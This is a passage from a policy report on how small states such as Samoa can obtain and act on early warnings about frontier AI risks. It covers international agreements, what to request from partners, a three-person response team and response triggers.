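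On early warning, however, the signatories mainly agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Google and Meta are not among them. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. But it is easy for states to join. The first list, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states, and a day later there were nine, including Sierra Leone.

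#### Agreements between two countries

Norway went further on its own on 12 November, when it signed a statement with Britain under which the British institute and AI Norway will exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do and the risks they pose (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI Norway is a hub inside the country's digitalisation agency, so Norway signed the statement without needing a separate safety institute. The statement creates no legal obligations, but the two governments plan a more detailed memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

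Norway's neighbours may benefit too. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 and plans to put frontier AI safety first, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Iceland and Estonia could ask Norway to pass on whatever Britain allows it to share.

### What to ask for, and who should receive it

A request for information about AI risks is better if it specifies what should trigger a warning, when the warning is due and where to send it, because a general request to "share information about AI risks" is easy to accept and then forget. For example, Samoa could ask a developer to email Samoa's cybersecurity team, by the day of release, if tests show that a new model can exploit any of ten listed products. Samoa should also offer something in return, since larger partners have many such requests.

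| Ask for | From whom | Offer in return |
|---|---|---|
| An alert when a new model can exploit software that the government uses | Developers that signed in Paris, and a larger partner's cybersecurity agency | A contact who answers at any hour and keeps confidences |
| A short summary of new test results, sorted by sector | Britain's or Singapore's institute | Test results in the national language |
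| Reports of incidents and near misses | Members of Singapore's proposed pilot | Reports from its own ministries, banks and hospitals |
| A practice attack on its systems | The World Bank and large technology companies | Permission to share the lessons with similar countries |
| A brief on a problem that small states share | The UN panel | Local evidence |

The fourth request follows a suggestion by Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI. Digital Watch reports that he said countries with little capacity could learn to defend themselves against AI-driven attacks through exercises with large technology companies.

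Informal contacts also matter, because a colleague abroad may answer in ten minutes a question that would take a month to settle by official letter. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* describes the network she is building as part of her work on AI for the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people. It includes Malta's AI coordinator, the Isle of Man's digital team and leaders of AI Singapore. Such a network depends on one person, so a deputy should know the same people.

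Three people are enough to use the information larger states send back. An analyst reads the reports and test results. A technician in the cybersecurity agency receives alerts and knows which systems the government runs. A senior official near the prime minister can order other ministries to act. The first two jobs are full-time, and the third takes perhaps a day a week. At the eight-person institute's cost per person, the three would cost about $360,000 a year. A poorer country could give the analyst's and technician's tasks to existing staff, provided it reduced their other work.

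Alerts may arrive at night, but the International Health Regulations already require each country to have a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. The duty officer there, or the cybersecurity agency's if there is one, could also take AI alerts and call the technician.

The analyst should write a two-page note each month on what has changed and what the government should do in response. The three should also agree in advance on a short list of triggers. For instance, if a developer reports that a model can take over unpatched mail servers, the technician updates every government mail server within 72 hours, and the senior official can order any server still not updated to be taken offline. If two banks report convincing fake voices in Samoan, all banks stop approving large payments by telephone.

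Twice a year, someone outside the team should send it an unannounced false alert and time the response. The analyst should also record which real warnings changed a decision. After a year, the team can stop following sources whose warnings never changed one and ask the others for more.
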